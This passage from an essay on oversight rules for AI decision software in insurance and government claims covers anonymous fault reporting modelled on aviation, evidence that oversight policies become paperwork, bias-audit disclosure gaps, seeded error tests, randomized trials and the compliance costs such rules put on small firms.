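An equivalent for AI decision systems could collect fault reports from every insurer that uses the same software. Suppose one reviewer at each of twelve insurers notices a short stay for a hip patient who lives alone. None of them could see a pattern from a single case, but someone reading all twelve reports could. Each report would need to keep the software's name and version so that other insurers can check whether they have the same fault.

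The aviation model fits AI review less well. A reviewer may never find out that she approved a wrong output, whereas a pilot usually knows when he has nearly hit a mountain. Pilots also had most to fear from the FAA, which could promise not to punish them. A reviewer is more likely to fear her employer, and a regulator's promise of leniency would not stop the employer from finding another reason to dismiss her. An AI reporting scheme would need to hide her identity from her employer or come with legal protection against retaliation.

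Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a fault is. If the scheme received twice as many reports about one product as about another, the first product might be more faulty, or it might have more users or users more willing to report faults.

### Objections to such rules

Critics say that oversight rules lead firms to produce documents instead of better decisions, and there is evidence for this. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make flawed software easier to adopt by making it look supervised. He wanted agencies to show beforehand that oversight would work.

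Firms may disclose little even under a law that requires disclosure. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish a bias audit. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found 18 audits. The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, because employers can largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

The garages that tested vehicle emissions had a legal duty to test honestly, yet those with more competitors passed more vehicles. A rule equalises costs between competitors only if breaking it costs more than following it. Regulators could make that more likely by asking firms for the results of seeded error tests, which measure how many deliberately planted errors reviewers catch. An insurer whose reviewers caught 5 per cent would find it hard to claim effective oversight. Because firms would then have a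 motive to plant easy errors, someone outside the firm should choose them.

The concurring opinion in the VA case raised the concern that legal risk will discourage useful experiments. But the fellow objected to the VA returning the same model to use after he had reported that it was slowing claims down. A randomized trial could have settled the matter early. If waiting times have a standard deviation of 60 days, the VA would need about 2,300 claims in each group, with and without the tool, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-day difference. At 1.5 million claims a year, it receives that many in little more than a day, though it would then have to wait for the decisions. A rule that allowed such trials, with a size limit and a stopping date, would prevent little useful experimentation.

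Small firms have a better complaint, because training materials, records and error tests have a large fixed cost, while reading time costs about the same per claim at any insurer. If the fixed costs are $120,000 a year, an insurer with 120,000 claims pays $1 per claim, and one with 6,000 claims pays $20. Such rules can therefore protect large companies from competition. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15 per cent, and the market for those suppliers became more concentrated.

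Legislators have partly allowed for this. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and the AI Act sets lower maximum fines for small companies. Exempting small insurers from oversight altogether would be harder to defend, because their patients need the same care. A regulator or trade association could instead build one set of test files for all of them. Twenty insurers with 6,000 claims each could share the $120,000 and pay $1 a claim, the same as their large rival, although each would still have to find staff to run the test.
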